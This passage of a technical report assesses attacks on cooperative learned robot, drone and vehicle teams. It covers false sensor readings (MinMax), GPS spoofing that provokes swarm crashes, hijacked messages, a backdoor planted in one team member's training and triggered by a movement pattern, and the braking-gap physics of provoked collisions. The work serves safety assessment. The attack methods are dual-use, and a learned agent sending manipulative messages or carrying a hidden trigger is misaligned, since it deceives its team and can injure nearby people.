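M is the set of members the adversary reaches, and U is the set of healthy ones. Q_c is the critic's estimate of future safety cost, and ν is the healthy members' correction to their usual actions. The limit on the correction's size is larger for members whose actions normally vary more.

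MinMax chooses the actions of all the affected members together, because two changes can be dangerous only in combination. For example, if only the south robot leaves late or only the west robot leaves early, there may be no trouble, but if both happen, the two robots may collide in the middle. Zhu and colleagues measure this effect by taking the cost that both changes add together and subtracting the costs that each would add alone.

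Once it has the target actions, MinMax searches for alterations within ±ε that bring each affected policy's output as close as possible to its target. The search took about 0.6 seconds per step in the hand experiment described below. A simulator can pause for the calculation, but a team in a warehouse makes several decisions a second, so the published version would be too slow to use live.

### The bound on added safety cost

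Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much harm an observation attack can do. If the adversary alters readings at one step and the team then returns to normal, the increase in expected safety cost is at most

2 m² ε L b ( p(s) + γ / (1 − γ) ).

- m is the number of members the adversary reaches.
- ε is the largest alteration it can make to a reading.
- L describes how sharply the most sensitive policy's action probabilities change when its readings change.
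- b sets the scale of the largest effect that one member's action can have on future safety cost.
- p(s) is the highest probability, over all possible joint actions, that the next state is unsafe.
- γ is the discount factor from the constrained Markov game.

The bound contains m² because it multiplies two limits that are each proportional to m. Altering the readings of m members can shift the probabilities of the team's joint actions by at most mLε. Changing the actions of m members can then change the future cost by at most m times the effect of changing one member's actions. The bound is therefore proportional to m²ε, so it doubles when the alterations double in size and quadruples when the number of affected members doubles.

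For an attack lasting K steps, the paper multiplies the bound by (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ) and uses the highest value of p in any state. This factor is about 9.6 for ten steps with γ = 0.99. The paper's bound for an attack that lasts a whole episode has an extra term in m³ε², because the affected team ends up in states it would otherwise rarely visit.

With γ = 0.99, the term γ/(1 − γ) equals 99, whereas p can never exceed 1. The bound is therefore almost the same for an empty junction as for one where a crash is imminent, so an assessor shouldn't read it as a forecast of collisions. L and b are also hard to measure for a real team. The formula is more useful for prompting assessors to ask how many members a single fault or intrusion could reach.

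### What MinMax did in simulation

In the main experiment, six learned policies controlled different parts of two simulated robotic hands turning objects. The safety cost rose by 1 at each step when a particular finger moved outside its permitted range. This cost did not measure collisions between robots.

The table shows the results for teams trained with four algorithms, with ε set to 0.06. The MinMax figures are for the version that uses the safety-cost critic.

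| Training algorithm | Safety cost without attack | Safety cost with random noise, 3 members | Safety cost with MinMax, 1 / 2 / 3 members | Team reward without attack | Team reward with MinMax, 3 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 / 10.7 / 21.4 | 618.7 | 626.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 13.2 / 18.8 / 26.3 | 632.9 | 634.9 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 35.3 / 43.1 / 46.8 | 542.7 | 552.4 |
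| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 106.5 / 126.4 / 129.8 | 526.3 | 537.6 |

The results for the MAPPO-Lag team show most clearly why a noise test can mislead. Random noise on three members' readings caused no violations, but targeted changes of the same maximum size raised the safety cost from 0 to 21.4. The reward rose slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6, and Zhu and colleagues recommend monitoring safety cost as well as reward.

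Random noise was sometimes harmful. On three members of the HASAC-Lag and MACPO teams, it raised the safety cost about as much as MinMax did. It also lowered HASAC-Lag's reward by roughly 8% and MACPO's by roughly 5%, which might have alerted an operator, whereas MinMax was harder to notice.

Much of the harm came from using the safety-cost critic to choose the alterations. An earlier attack that also used this critic, but ignored how the healthy members would respond, raised the MAPPO-Lag team's safety cost to 18.6. The difference from the newer attack's 21.4 is modest, given that costs varied widely between runs.

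The measured costs also grew more slowly than the square of the number of members attacked. For the WCMASAC team, MinMax added about 6 to the cost when it affected one member, 12 when it affected two and 19 when it affected three. Quadratic growth from 6 would have given 24 and 54. Larger alterations did not always do more harm. With two or three affected members, the attack on this team was strongest at an ε of around 0.06. These results are compatible with the bound, which is only an upper limit.

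In another simulation, six policies jointly controlled one running robot, and the safety cost counted steps spent too close to a moving obstacle. Here the most harmful version of MinMax used the reward critic to push the team towards actions with a high predicted reward. Those actions were less safe, although the attack did not target safety violations. The equivalent at the junction would be false readings that prompt robots to cross faster.

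### The driving results

Zhu and colleagues also tested MinMax at a simulated four-way junction without traffic lights, which is much closer to the warehouse example. Six vehicles each ran their own policy. The safety cost depended on time to collision, the time two vehicles would take to hit each other if they kept their current velocities:

cₜ = k Σ max(0, τ − TTCᵢⱼ),

where the sum covers pairs of vehicles that are close together, τ is a time threshold and k is a scaling factor. With a threshold of 3 seconds, for example, a pair 1 second from collision adds 2k. A pair that stays 2.9 seconds from collision for 20 steps adds the same amount. A higher total can therefore mean a few serious near misses or many mild ones, and a vehicle can add to it without touching another.

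The adversary attacked a team trained with WCMASAC by altering one vehicle's readings, with an ε of 0.04. Choosing the target action first, as MinMax does, produced a higher average cost than altering the readings directly. The attack was strongest when the adversary assumed that the healthy vehicles could make moderate corrections. Predictions that included such corrections were also closer to what the healthy vehicles did next.

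This test of MinMax's components shows that false readings in one vehicle can bring a simulated team closer to collision. The paper reports no crash counts for the test. An assessor would need them, both with and without the attack, to know how often the other vehicles failed to recover.

### A position error that makes other drones collide

Research on drone swarms does report crashes. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* tested two swarm controllers in simulation, with an error of 5 or 10 metres in one drone's GPS position. The researchers introduced the error in software, without radio equipment.

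Each controller balances reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and keeping the swarm together. When one drone's position reading is wrong, it drifts and reports the false position to the others. A neighbour may then appear too far from the group, and the controller pulls it back in. If an obstacle or another drone lies in the way, that pull can outweigh the command to avoid it.

Under the Vicsek controller, which gives priority to formation, a neighbour of the misled drone hit an obstacle, while under the Olfati-Saber controller, two drones other than the misled one hit each other. In one case, the pull towards the misled drone trapped a neighbour between an obstacle and the surrounding drones, and another drone flew into that neighbour. In a second case, a neighbour swerved around an obstacle and crossed another drone's path.

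The researchers built a tool that searches for harmful errors before a mission. It relies on the way a drone's path around an obstacle can change with the duration of an error. Suppose a drone passes the obstacle on the left when there is no error, and on the right when a neighbour's error lasts for the whole mission. An error of some duration in between may send it straight into the obstacle, and a tester who tried only the two extremes would miss the collision.

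The table shows the percentage of simulated missions in which the tool found at least one harmful error. It ran 100 missions for each combination, and none had a collision without an attack.

| Controller and position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek, 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber, 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber, 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

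The tool searches for the worst timing and the most vulnerable pair of drones, so these percentages are not crash rates for ordinary position errors. With five drones, the Vicsek controller and a 10-metre error, an earlier version of the tool found harm in 49% of missions, compared with 8% for a random search. The study also counted a mission as harmed if a drone stopped making progress, so not every harmed mission involved a collision.

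Larger swarms were more vulnerable, probably because more drones started in the same area and so flew closer together. The harmful errors were brief, lasting 8 seconds on average with the Vicsek controller and 1.15 seconds with the Olfati-Saber controller. Many detectors don't flag errors below 10 metres, because ordinary satellite positioning can be off by that much.

Engineers wrote both controllers by hand, so the study does not show that a learned team would fail in the same way. The same mechanism could still affect one, because a policy trained to stay in formation and avoid collisions also has to balance the two, and it may have learned that balance only with accurate positions. The percentages can't be applied to learned teams, because both controllers relied entirely on satellite positions to avoid collisions. Robots that measure the distance to their neighbours directly would have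 a second source of information, and developers of learned teams can include false positions in training.

The same paper mentions that 46 drones crashed during a show in Hong Kong because of jammed satellite signals. Show drones normally fly planned routes, so the incident illustrates a dependence on satellite positioning but provides little evidence about learned cooperation.

### Raven and the difference between learned and hand-written controllers

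Raven, the search tool in *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, looks for false data that would be hard to notice. It keeps the errors within the normal range of sensor noise and consistent over space and time. It tries to use as few false readings as possible, and sometimes one was enough to cause a collision. The researchers traced the failures to five design flaws in the two collision-avoidance methods they tested, ORCA and GLAS.

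ORCA is a hand-written geometric rule. Each robot calculates which velocities would lead to a collision and makes half of the change needed to avoid it. GLAS is partly learned. Its neural network learns by imitating a central planner that can see every robot, rather than by reinforcement learning from a team reward, and a separate safety component modifies the network's output.

Raven is therefore closer to the warehouse example than the swarm study, but neither method is a cooperative learned policy in the sense used here. ORCA's failures are still relevant to a learned team, because developers may use a similar rule as a safety filter. If the filter receives the same false position as the policy, it may allow the action that causes the crash. Raven's results come from both simulators and laboratory drones, so an assessor relying on them should check which controller collided in which setting.

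### False messages between members

An attack on messages can leave every sensor reading correct. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023) studied an adversary that can change messages in transit between team members in *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*. The members had learned what to tell one another in 16-bit messages.

The adversary needed recordings of the members' observations, messages and actions, and access to the same observations and messages during the attack. It did not need the policies' parameters, the team reward or any practice against the team. It used the recordings to train imitations of the policies and to infer which situations the team preferred, treating the team's usual behaviour as desirable. This much access is hard to get, although an intruder on a poorly protected network might obtain it.

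The researchers compared the attack with flipping the same number of bits at random. The trained attack did more harm in all three simulated tasks. In one task, random flipping had almost no effect because the team members could also rely on their own observations. An operator who tests a team only with random transmission errors could wrongly conclude that the team doesn't depend on its messages.

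The attack could succeed by changing only a small part of the messages. In one task, it flipped 7.5% of the bits, while a version that wrote entirely new messages changed 38.7% and did less harm per changed bit. Wu and colleagues also report favourable results for the attack on small laboratory robots at the Robotarium, a shared research facility.

The paper's collision figures count each time a robot touched the target it was supposed to reach, so more collisions meant better performance. The attack reduced the number of collisions. The study shows that false messages can send robots to the wrong place, but it does not measure crashes between robots.

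A genuine team member may also send false messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2021), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained one self-interested agent alongside a cooperative team in simulated coverage and path-planning tasks. The agent learned to send manipulative messages and outperformed the team. Encrypting the link would not have helped, because the agent was a legitimate sender.

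### Tampered training

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in training and later activates with a trigger. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows that tampering with one member can be enough to make a whole team fail.

In the study, the attacker is either a participant who supplies one of the team's members or a contractor who trains the policies for someone else. In both cases the attacker retrains a working policy with some altered observations and rewards but leaves the network's structure unchanged, so inspecting the network's design would reveal nothing unusual.

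The trigger is a pattern of movement by something the tampered team member can see, such as an enemy unit in StarCraft, so the attacker needs no access to the team's sensors or messages after deployment. The pattern unfolds over several steps, which works because the policies have memory. The harmful behaviour can start after the pattern has ended, so someone reviewing a crash might not connect the two.

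Ordinary testing is unlikely to produce such a trigger by chance. If a passing object can move in one of five ways at each step, there are 3,125 possible sequences over five steps, and the right one may work only at particular distances from the tampered member. So a clean test record is weak evidence against tampering when the developer can't account for who trained each policy.

Fang and colleagues tested the BLAST backdoor on teams trained with three algorithms, in StarCraft and a simulated pursuit task. They report a high success rate, little change in normal performance and resistance to three existing defences. Fang and colleagues note that some earlier attacks had to tamper with every team member, while *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, describes an earlier one that manipulates a single agent's observations or rewards during training. The BLAST experiments measured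 failure at the team's task in simulated games, so they do not establish how reliably a backdoor could make physical robots collide.

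## Calculating when a provoked conflict becomes a crash

Few of the attacks described so far came with a crash count. Whether a provoked conflict ends in contact depends largely on measurable factors such as speed, distance, delay and braking. The calculation is simplest for two team members, a leader and a follower travelling behind it.

### The minimum following gap

Suppose the leader brakes as hard as it can until it stops. The follower keeps its old speed for a delay ρ, which covers noticing the braking, choosing an action and building up brake force. It then brakes to a stop too. A vehicle at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b stops in a distance v²/(2b). The follower avoids the leader if the gap at the start is at least

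d = v_F ρ + v_F²/(2b_F) − v_L²/(2b_L),

where F marks the follower and L the leader. The terms are the distance the follower covers during the delay, plus its braking distance, minus the leader's braking distance.

The table gives the gap needed when both members travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h).

| Braking | Delay of 0.1 s | Delay of 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 6 m/s² | 2.5 m | 12.5 m |
| Leader at 8 m/s², follower at 6 m/s² | 15.5 m | 25.5 m |

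With equal brakes, the two braking distances cancel and only the delay matters. A leader with better brakes adds 13 m to the gap the follower needs, whatever the delay, so a faster radio link can't make up for the follower's weaker brakes.

A hostile member can also create a conflict by pulling in front of another vehicle at low speed. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (Barkai, Kreiss and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation for small rail pods that may cruise at three times the speed of a pod joining the line. With identical brakes and no delay, the paper's condition reduces to a gap of (v_F² − v_L²)/(2b) plus a fixed safety distance, where v_F is the follower's speed, v_L is the newcomer's speed and b is the braking deceleration. If both brake at 6 m/s², a follower at 25 m/s would need 46 m behind a newcomer at a third of that speed, before adding the fixed distance or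 any allowance for delay.

The formula compares only the places where the two vehicles stop. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that a follower with better brakes can hit the leader before they stop, even if its stopping point is behind the leader's. If the follower brakes at 8 m/s², the leader at 6 m/s² and the delay is 0.5 s, the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the follower gains 0.75 m on the leader during the delay and another 2.25 m before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of 3 m.

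### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known published version of this calculation is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS allows for a follower that is speeding up at a rate a when the leader starts to brake:

d = v_F ρ + ½aρ² + (v_F + aρ)²/(2b_F) − v_L²/(2b_L),

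or zero if the result is negative. With equal braking of 6 m/s², a delay of 0.5 s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the gap at 25 m/s rises from 12.5 m to 17 m. The extra term matters for a team under attack, because a false message or reading could make the follower accelerate at the wrong moment.

Under RSS, when the gap becomes too small, the follower has the delay ρ in which to react, and must then brake at b_F or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower that does this never hits the leader from behind, as long as the leader doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_L. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal safety theorems for vehicles travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions.

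In ordinary traffic, b_L is the hardest braking that a driver can reasonably expect, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set it. An adversary has no reason to respect that limit, so an assessor should instead use the hardest braking the hostile machine can physically achieve. If that machine could stop almost instantly by hitting a barrier, the follower needs a gap equal to its own full stopping distance, which is 64.6 m in the 0.5 s case.

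The choice of b_F matters just as much. Koopman and colleagues calculate gaps at 25 m/s, assuming the follower may accelerate at 0.3 g during a 0.5 s delay, where g is 9.8 m/s². A follower that can brake at 0.6 g needs 40.5 m behind a leader that can brake at 1 g. A follower that can brake at only 0.05 g on ice needs 695 m behind the same leader.

The minimum gap also shows which collisions were preventable, meaning that a competent controller could have avoided them given the adversary's physical limits. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, trained adversarial lead cars in simulation to make a following car hit them. They limited the lead car to speeds of 12 to 30 m/s and braking of 6 m/s² so that every crash would be the follower's mistake. The follower's training examples aimed for a gap of 2 seconds, or 50 m at 25 m/s. On their most slippery road, with a friction coefficient of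 0.4, the follower could brake at about 3.9 m/s². With a delay of 0.5 s, it would need a gap of about 40 m, so a crash from the intended gap would be preventable, but one from a 1-second gap might not be.

### Short gaps depend on the link

A radio link shortens the delay because the follower learns of the braking command directly, without waiting for its sensors to detect a change in speed. *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic* (2016) cites a worst-case radio delay of 22 milliseconds and brakes that take up to 100 milliseconds to reach the commanded pressure. The two delays total 0.12 s, during which a vehicle at 25 m/s travels about 3 m.

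Real cars can hold gaps of that size, at least at low speed. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) kept production cars less than 3 m apart as they moved off together, as if at a traffic light. Each car received data only from the one ahead, and spacing errors stayed below 20 cm during the start. The controller was hand-designed, not learned. In their review of earlier work, the smallest gap demonstrated with a mix of real vehicles was 0.3 s, or 7.5 m at 25 m/s.

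With equal brakes, a 7.5 m gap is more than enough for a delay of 0.1 s but too little for 0.5 s. If an adversary blocks the link and the follower has to rely on slower sensing, a team that keeps 2.5 m gaps will need 12.5 m. A follower dropping back at 1 m/s takes 10 seconds to open the extra 10 m, and hard braking by the leader during that time can cause a crash.

The link also has to carry the right information. In the simulations in *Including Follower Dynamics in Beaconing for Platooning Safety* (2025), vehicles drove 5 m apart. A messaging scheme that accounted only for braking by the lead vehicle consistently led to crashes when a vehicle further back braked. A version that also accounted for followers' braking kept the gaps at about 3 m or more. A hostile vehicle in the middle of a line could exploit the first scheme's omission by braking, without altering any messages.

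Barkai and colleagues prove that if the first pair in their line of vehicles stays safe and the follower in that pair never rolls backwards, every pair behind it stays safe too. The proof assumes perfect communication between vehicles, so it doesn't apply to a team whose messages an adversary can block or alter.

### How fast the members hit

When the gap is too short, the next thing to calculate is the closing speed, the difference between the two members' speeds at contact. Take the pair at 25 m/s with equal braking of 6 m/s², a delay of 0.5 s and a gap of 10 m, which is 2.5 m too short:

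1. During the delay the leader slows by 3 m/s, and the gap shrinks by 0.75 m to 9.25 m.
2. Both members then brake equally, so the follower keeps closing at 3 m/s.
3. The gap disappears about 3.1 s later. At that moment the leader is travelling at 3.5 m/s and the follower at 6.5 m/s, so they touch at a closing speed of 3 m/s.

For members that start at the same speed with a gap x, the closing speed u is the smaller of the values given by

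u² = (b_L ρ)² + 2(b_L − b_F)(x − ½b_L ρ²) and u² = 2b_F(d − x).

The left-hand equation covers contact while the leader is still moving, and the right-hand one covers contact after the leader has stopped. Both assume that the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower and that contact occurs after the delay.

If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the closing speed at impact rises to 7.2 m/s with an initial gap of 10 m. With an 18 m gap it is 9.2 m/s, because the follower brakes less strongly and the speed difference has longer to grow. Widening the gap can therefore make the impact harder if the gap is still shorter than the minimum needed to avoid a collision.

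When two equally heavy cars collide at a relative speed of 3 m/s and don't rebound, each car's speed changes by 1.5 m/s, or 5.4 km/h. *The relationship between road traffic collision dynamics and traumatic brain injury pathology* found no moderate or severe brain injury among car occupants when the speed change was below 19 km/h. But *A multimodal approach for assessing the risk of cervical spine injury* cites crash data in which many occupants reported neck complaints after changes of 15 km/h or less.

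### Second impacts and swerves

If a third member of the same mass is 10 m behind the follower and starts braking 0.5 s after it, the third member would hit the follower at a relative speed of 3 m/s even without the collision ahead. But that collision instantly cuts the follower's speed from 6.5 to 5 m/s, when the third member is 1.5 m behind and travelling at 9.5 m/s. The third member therefore hits at a relative speed of 4.5 m/s, with 2.25 times the energy. A rebound in the first collision would make the second even harder.

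Braking as hard as possible can also be the wrong choice for the middle vehicle. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) simulated 10,000 three-vehicle emergencies with gaps of 5 to 10 m and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s. The rear vehicle had weaker brakes than the middle one and reacted later. When all three braked as hard as they could, 93.9% of runs ended in a collision, with an average harm score of 33.6. When the middle vehicle used the constant braking rate that minimised total harm, the figures fell to 85.2% and 9.9. Combining that rule with a learned braking policy reduced them to about 59% and 5.7.

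The middle vehicle needs to know the others' speeds and braking limits to make this choice. The experiment had no adversary, but false values could presumably lead the vehicle to choose a more harmful response.

A swerve can turn a mild contact into a severe one. In the 10 m example, the follower is still travelling at 22 m/s one second after the leader starts braking. If it swerves then and hits a stopped vehicle, the closing speed is 22 m/s instead of 3 m/s, and the impact has 54 times the energy. If it swerves into the path of an oncoming vehicle, the gap between them must cover both stopping distances, which is 129 m if each vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay.

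Koopman and colleagues note that steering also uses grip needed for braking. If the tyres can provide 6 m/s² in total and a turn uses 4 m/s², only about 4.5 m/s² remains for braking.

### Position errors

The gap in the formula is the true one, but a team acts on the gap it measures. If two members calculate their separation from reported positions, and each position can be wrong by up to e, then

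true separation ≥ reported separation − 2e.

The worst case occurs when the errors point in opposite directions and the members are closer than they appear. An error that shifts both positions equally cancels out. If only one position is wrong, the loss is at most e. A member that measures the distance directly by radar needs to allow only for the radar's error.

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) simulated delivery drones with a cooperative learned policy. They counted any approach within 100 m as a near collision and allowed position errors of up to 60 m, which satellite positioning can produce among tall buildings. Two drones' errors can add up to 120 m, so drones that appear 100 m apart could be in the same place. The 60 m limit applied separately to each horizontal direction, so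 diagonal errors could reach 85 m per drone, or 170 m for the pair.

The team often did better than this worst case. A policy trained only on accurate positions had almost no near collisions until about 25% of observations were false. At 95%, it had about 18 per run.

### Warehouse robots and drones

At the warehouse junction, robots cross one another's paths, so the other robot's braking distance no longer helps. Suppose the east robot travels at 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts after 0.5 s. It covers 1 m during the delay and 2 m while braking, so it can avoid a collision if it is at least 3 m away when the hostile north robot drives into the junction. If it is only 2.5 m away, it reaches the junction still moving at 1 m/s. Position errors of 0.1 m per robot raise the safe distance to 3.2 m.

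A slow robot can usually stop and wait, but the drones in Zongo and colleagues' simulation could only change speed within a range of 7.5 to 36 m/s. The simulation modelled the Amazon MK30, with a cruising speed of 20 m/s, and let each drone change speed by 2.57 m/s in each one-second step.

If two of these drones are approaching a crossing at right angles, each 100 m away, and one slows as quickly as it can while the other keeps its course and speed, the slowing drone is only 32 m from the crossing when the other passes through. To keep 100 m apart, it would have to start slowing about 220 m from the crossing. A false position can delay its response until too little of that distance is left, and the drone cannot stop as a fallback.

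Impact energy helps to compare such different machines. When masses m₁ and m₂ meet at closing speed u and don't rebound, the energy that goes into damage is

E = ½ · m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) · u².

The road vehicle masses in the table are two of those used in Wang and colleagues' simulation, and the drone speed is the MK30's cruising speed. The robot speed and the robot and drone masses are round figures for illustration, which an assessor should replace with the manufacturer's values.

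| Contact | Masses | Closing speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles, equal braking, 10 m gap | 4.5 t and 5.5 t | 3 m/s | 11 kJ |
| Road vehicles, leader brakes harder, 10 m gap | 4.5 t and 5.5 t | 7.2 m/s | 64 kJ |
| Swerve into a stopped road vehicle | 4.5 t and 5.5 t | 22 m/s | 599 kJ |
| Two warehouse robots, head-on | 300 kg each | 4 m/s | 1.2 kJ |
| Two delivery drones, head-on | 30 kg each | 40 m/s | 12 kJ |

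The drones' collision has about as much energy as the mildest vehicle contact, but the drones then fall. Falling from 50 m would add almost 15 kJ to each, ignoring air resistance. The robots' collision energy is small, but a 300 kg robot can crush someone against a shelf even at low speed. The brain-injury study found no moderate or severe cases among pedestrians and other unprotected road users below a speed change of 8 km/h. A robot moving at 2 m/s (7.2 km/h) is only slightly below that threshold, which doesn't account for crushing.

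### A procedure for any team

1. List every way that two members, or a member and a person or object, could meet: following, crossing or head-on.
2. Measure the highest speeds, the longest delay with and without the link, the follower's weakest braking (loaded, worn and on the worst permitted surface) and the strongest braking a hostile member could achieve.
3. Calculate the minimum distance. Use the RSS formula for following, one full stopping distance for crossing and the sum of both for head-on meetings. If the follower has better brakes, check the moment when the speeds match. If a member can't stop, calculate how much it can slow down instead.
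4. Add 2e for position error, or less if members measure the distance directly.
5. Compare the result with the smallest distance the team keeps in operation. If the team keeps enough distance, a crash in testing is preventable and counts against the team's control system. If it doesn't, an adversary may be able to cause a crash that no policy could avoid, and the operator needs lower speeds or larger gaps.
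6. Where the distance is too short, calculate the closing speed and energy, then repeat for the member behind and for the likeliest swerve.

The answer will be wrong if any of these assumptions fails:

- **Braking stays constant.** Hot brakes, slopes, turns and patches of ice can all change it during a stop.
- **The follower brakes when it should.** The formula describes a competent controller, and a frozen policy may do something else unless a safety filter enforces the margin.
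- **The delay has a known limit.** Lost messages can lengthen it. In *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025), which simulated lines of vehicles with lost messages, a collision became highly likely once the front vehicle's braking exceeded a certain level.
- **Position errors stay within e.** An adversary may be able to exceed the errors seen in normal use.
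- **Each pair behaves independently.** Massow and colleagues limit the length of their lines because small disturbances can grow from one car to the next, so a gap that is safe for two members may be too short for the tenth.

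## Ranking deployment settings by exposure

A deployment's exposure is how easily someone could provoke a conflict and who would get hurt in a crash. Both depend on where the team works. Exposure is separate from speeds, gaps and brakes, which determine whether a provoked conflict can end in a crash.

### Six questions about a deployment

An assessor can estimate exposure by asking:

1. Does the learned policy have the last word on motion? If another component can overrule the policy, an attack has to get past that component too. The protection is weaker if both rely on the same sensors.
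2. Do members share a signal that someone could corrupt? False data in a satellite positioning signal, a radio channel or a traffic feed can mislead many members at once. Zhu and colleagues' bound on added safety cost grows with the square of the number affected.
3. Can outsiders join the team or come near it? If so, they may be able to provoke a conflict just by moving.
4. Is the spacing shorter than the safe gap? If it is, even a good policy may not prevent a crash.
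5. Are people within reach? This includes passengers, staff on the same floor and anyone underneath a drone.
6. Is there a safe way to stop? A warehouse robot can brake and wait. A drone has to land, and to do that safely it needs to know where it is.

Adding up the answers would give a misleading score. If a separate controller with its own reliable sensors checks every movement, an adversary who fools the learned policy may only slow the team down, however bad the other answers are. Shared signals, outsiders and short gaps make a crash easier to provoke, while nearby people and the lack of a safe stop make it more harmful.

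A policy that runs only in a simulator does not yet expose anyone to collisions, so the assessor also needs to know whether cooperative reinforcement learning is in service, on trial, or only simulated in a given setting.

### Warehouse floors and DeepFleet

In mid-2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 facilities, and introduced an AI system called DeepFleet (The Robot Report, *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot*, 2025). Scott Dressner, a vice president at Amazon Robotics, said that DeepFleet coordinates the robots' movements and compared it to a city's traffic management system. Amazon expected it to improve travel times by 10%.

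The company's technical paper, *DEEPFLEET* (2025), describes DeepFleet as four neural networks that forecast how the robots on a warehouse floor will move, not as a learned policy that steers a million robots. A central coordinator issues the robots' tasks. The networks learned to predict what robots would do next from recordings of hundreds of thousands of them. Training used no team reward and no trial and error, so DeepFleet is not a cooperative learned policy in the sense used here. The paper names congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling as possible uses, and it presents applications beyond simulation as a hope for the future.

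The forecasts are also too coarse to keep robots apart. Amazon's researchers had each model predict 60 seconds of movement on seven floors, using a week of data held back from training. The most accurate model's predicted paths were 8.68 m from the true ones on average, even after a correction for differences in timing. The same model estimated the share of time robots lost to congestion with an error of only 3.4%. A planner could use such a forecast to avoid a busy aisle, but not to predict whether two robots will touch.

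The paper gives only indirect evidence about which layer prevents collisions. In one model's forecasts, each simulated robot must reserve the locations it will pass through, and it waits if another robot has already reserved one. Another model sometimes sends two robots to the same cell, and the simulator then gives the cell to the robot with the more confident prediction. The paper compares this to how the live controller resolves conflicts. So a separate controller probably decides which robot may occupy each space on the real floor, with the learned forecasts, if Amazon uses them there, informing the planning above it. Assessors of a similar system should ask for its controller's design, because preventing collisions depends on that controller.

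Research on robot path planning is moving towards a similar division of work. The DeepFleet paper describes several methods from 2024 onwards that use a learned model to guide a hand-written search for routes. If the search still rejects conflicting routes, misleading the model wastes time but does not cause a crash. Teams that choose their own movements with a cooperative learned policy have appeared in simulated warehouse tasks, such as those Andam and colleagues attacked.

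Collisions still happen in warehouses where a central system directs the robots. In July 2021, according to the online grocer Ocado, three robots collided at its warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. Ocado evacuated the building and cancelled thousands of orders. It did not attribute the collision to an attack. The robots, which run on a grid above stacks of storage bins, are of a size that releases little energy in a collision, so most of the harm came from the fire. An assessor should therefore consider fire as well as impact energy.

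Warehouses have the advantage that outsiders can't easily enter and robots can usually stop where they are. But Amazon's Titan robots can carry more than 1,100 kg, and its Proteus robots work around employees. A false position could also defeat a system that reserves floor space for each robot, because the controller would reserve the wrong area.

### Learned cruise control on 100 cars

A learned policy has controlled the speed of real vehicles in public traffic. In November 2022 the CIRCLES research consortium ran 100 automated vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls it the largest field test of automated vehicles meant to smooth traffic, and confirms that reinforcement learning produced the controllers. According to *Control of multi-agent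 systems* (2023), Nissan, GM and Toyota took part, and the organisers trained more than 150 drivers to follow two fixed routes.

The cars were supposed to damp stop-and-go waves, in which one driver's braking spreads backwards through dense traffic. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller developed for this road. The controller's inputs are the car's own speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead, the gap between them, and a target speed calculated from a commercial feed of average traffic speeds. The cars do not send messages to each other.

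In training, one learned car drove in front of 24 simulated human drivers. It never met another learned car, so it could not learn the mutual reliance that a hostile team member can exploit. The 100 cars shared a goal, but their controller had not been trained to cooperate with other learned cars. Testing a fleet of such cars against a hostile driver would therefore provide little evidence about teams that had learned to cooperate.

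A fixed rule overrides this controller and brakes at 3 m/s² when the estimated time to collision falls to 6 seconds. For safety, the estimate uses a value higher than the car's actual speed, so when both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, the rule intervenes at any gap below 30 m.

That minimum would not protect the car from a hostile leader. By the following-gap formula, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 75 m behind a leader that brakes at 6 m/s² from the same speed, even with no delay. With a gap of 30 m, it would hit the leader at a closing speed of about 13 m/s unless the driver or the car's own emergency braking prevented it. The learned cars tend to leave larger gaps than human drivers do, so 30 m is a lower limit rather than their usual spacing. An assessor told that a team has a failsafe should still ask how hard it can brake and what leader behavior it was designed for.

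Many cars share the traffic feed, so false data in it could change all their target speeds at once. But the braking rule doesn't use the feed, so an adversary would also have to deceive a car's own sensors or brake in front of it to create a conflict that the rule could not handle. Lichtlé and colleagues tested the controller's fuel savings in simulation, without an adversary.

### Learned speed limits on the same road

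The later system on Interstate 24 runs a cooperative learned policy continuously, but its agents are speed-limit signs rather than vehicles. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 sign controllers along 17 miles of the road. The system went live on 8 March 2024 and made about 35 million decisions in its first six months, covering 28 million trips.

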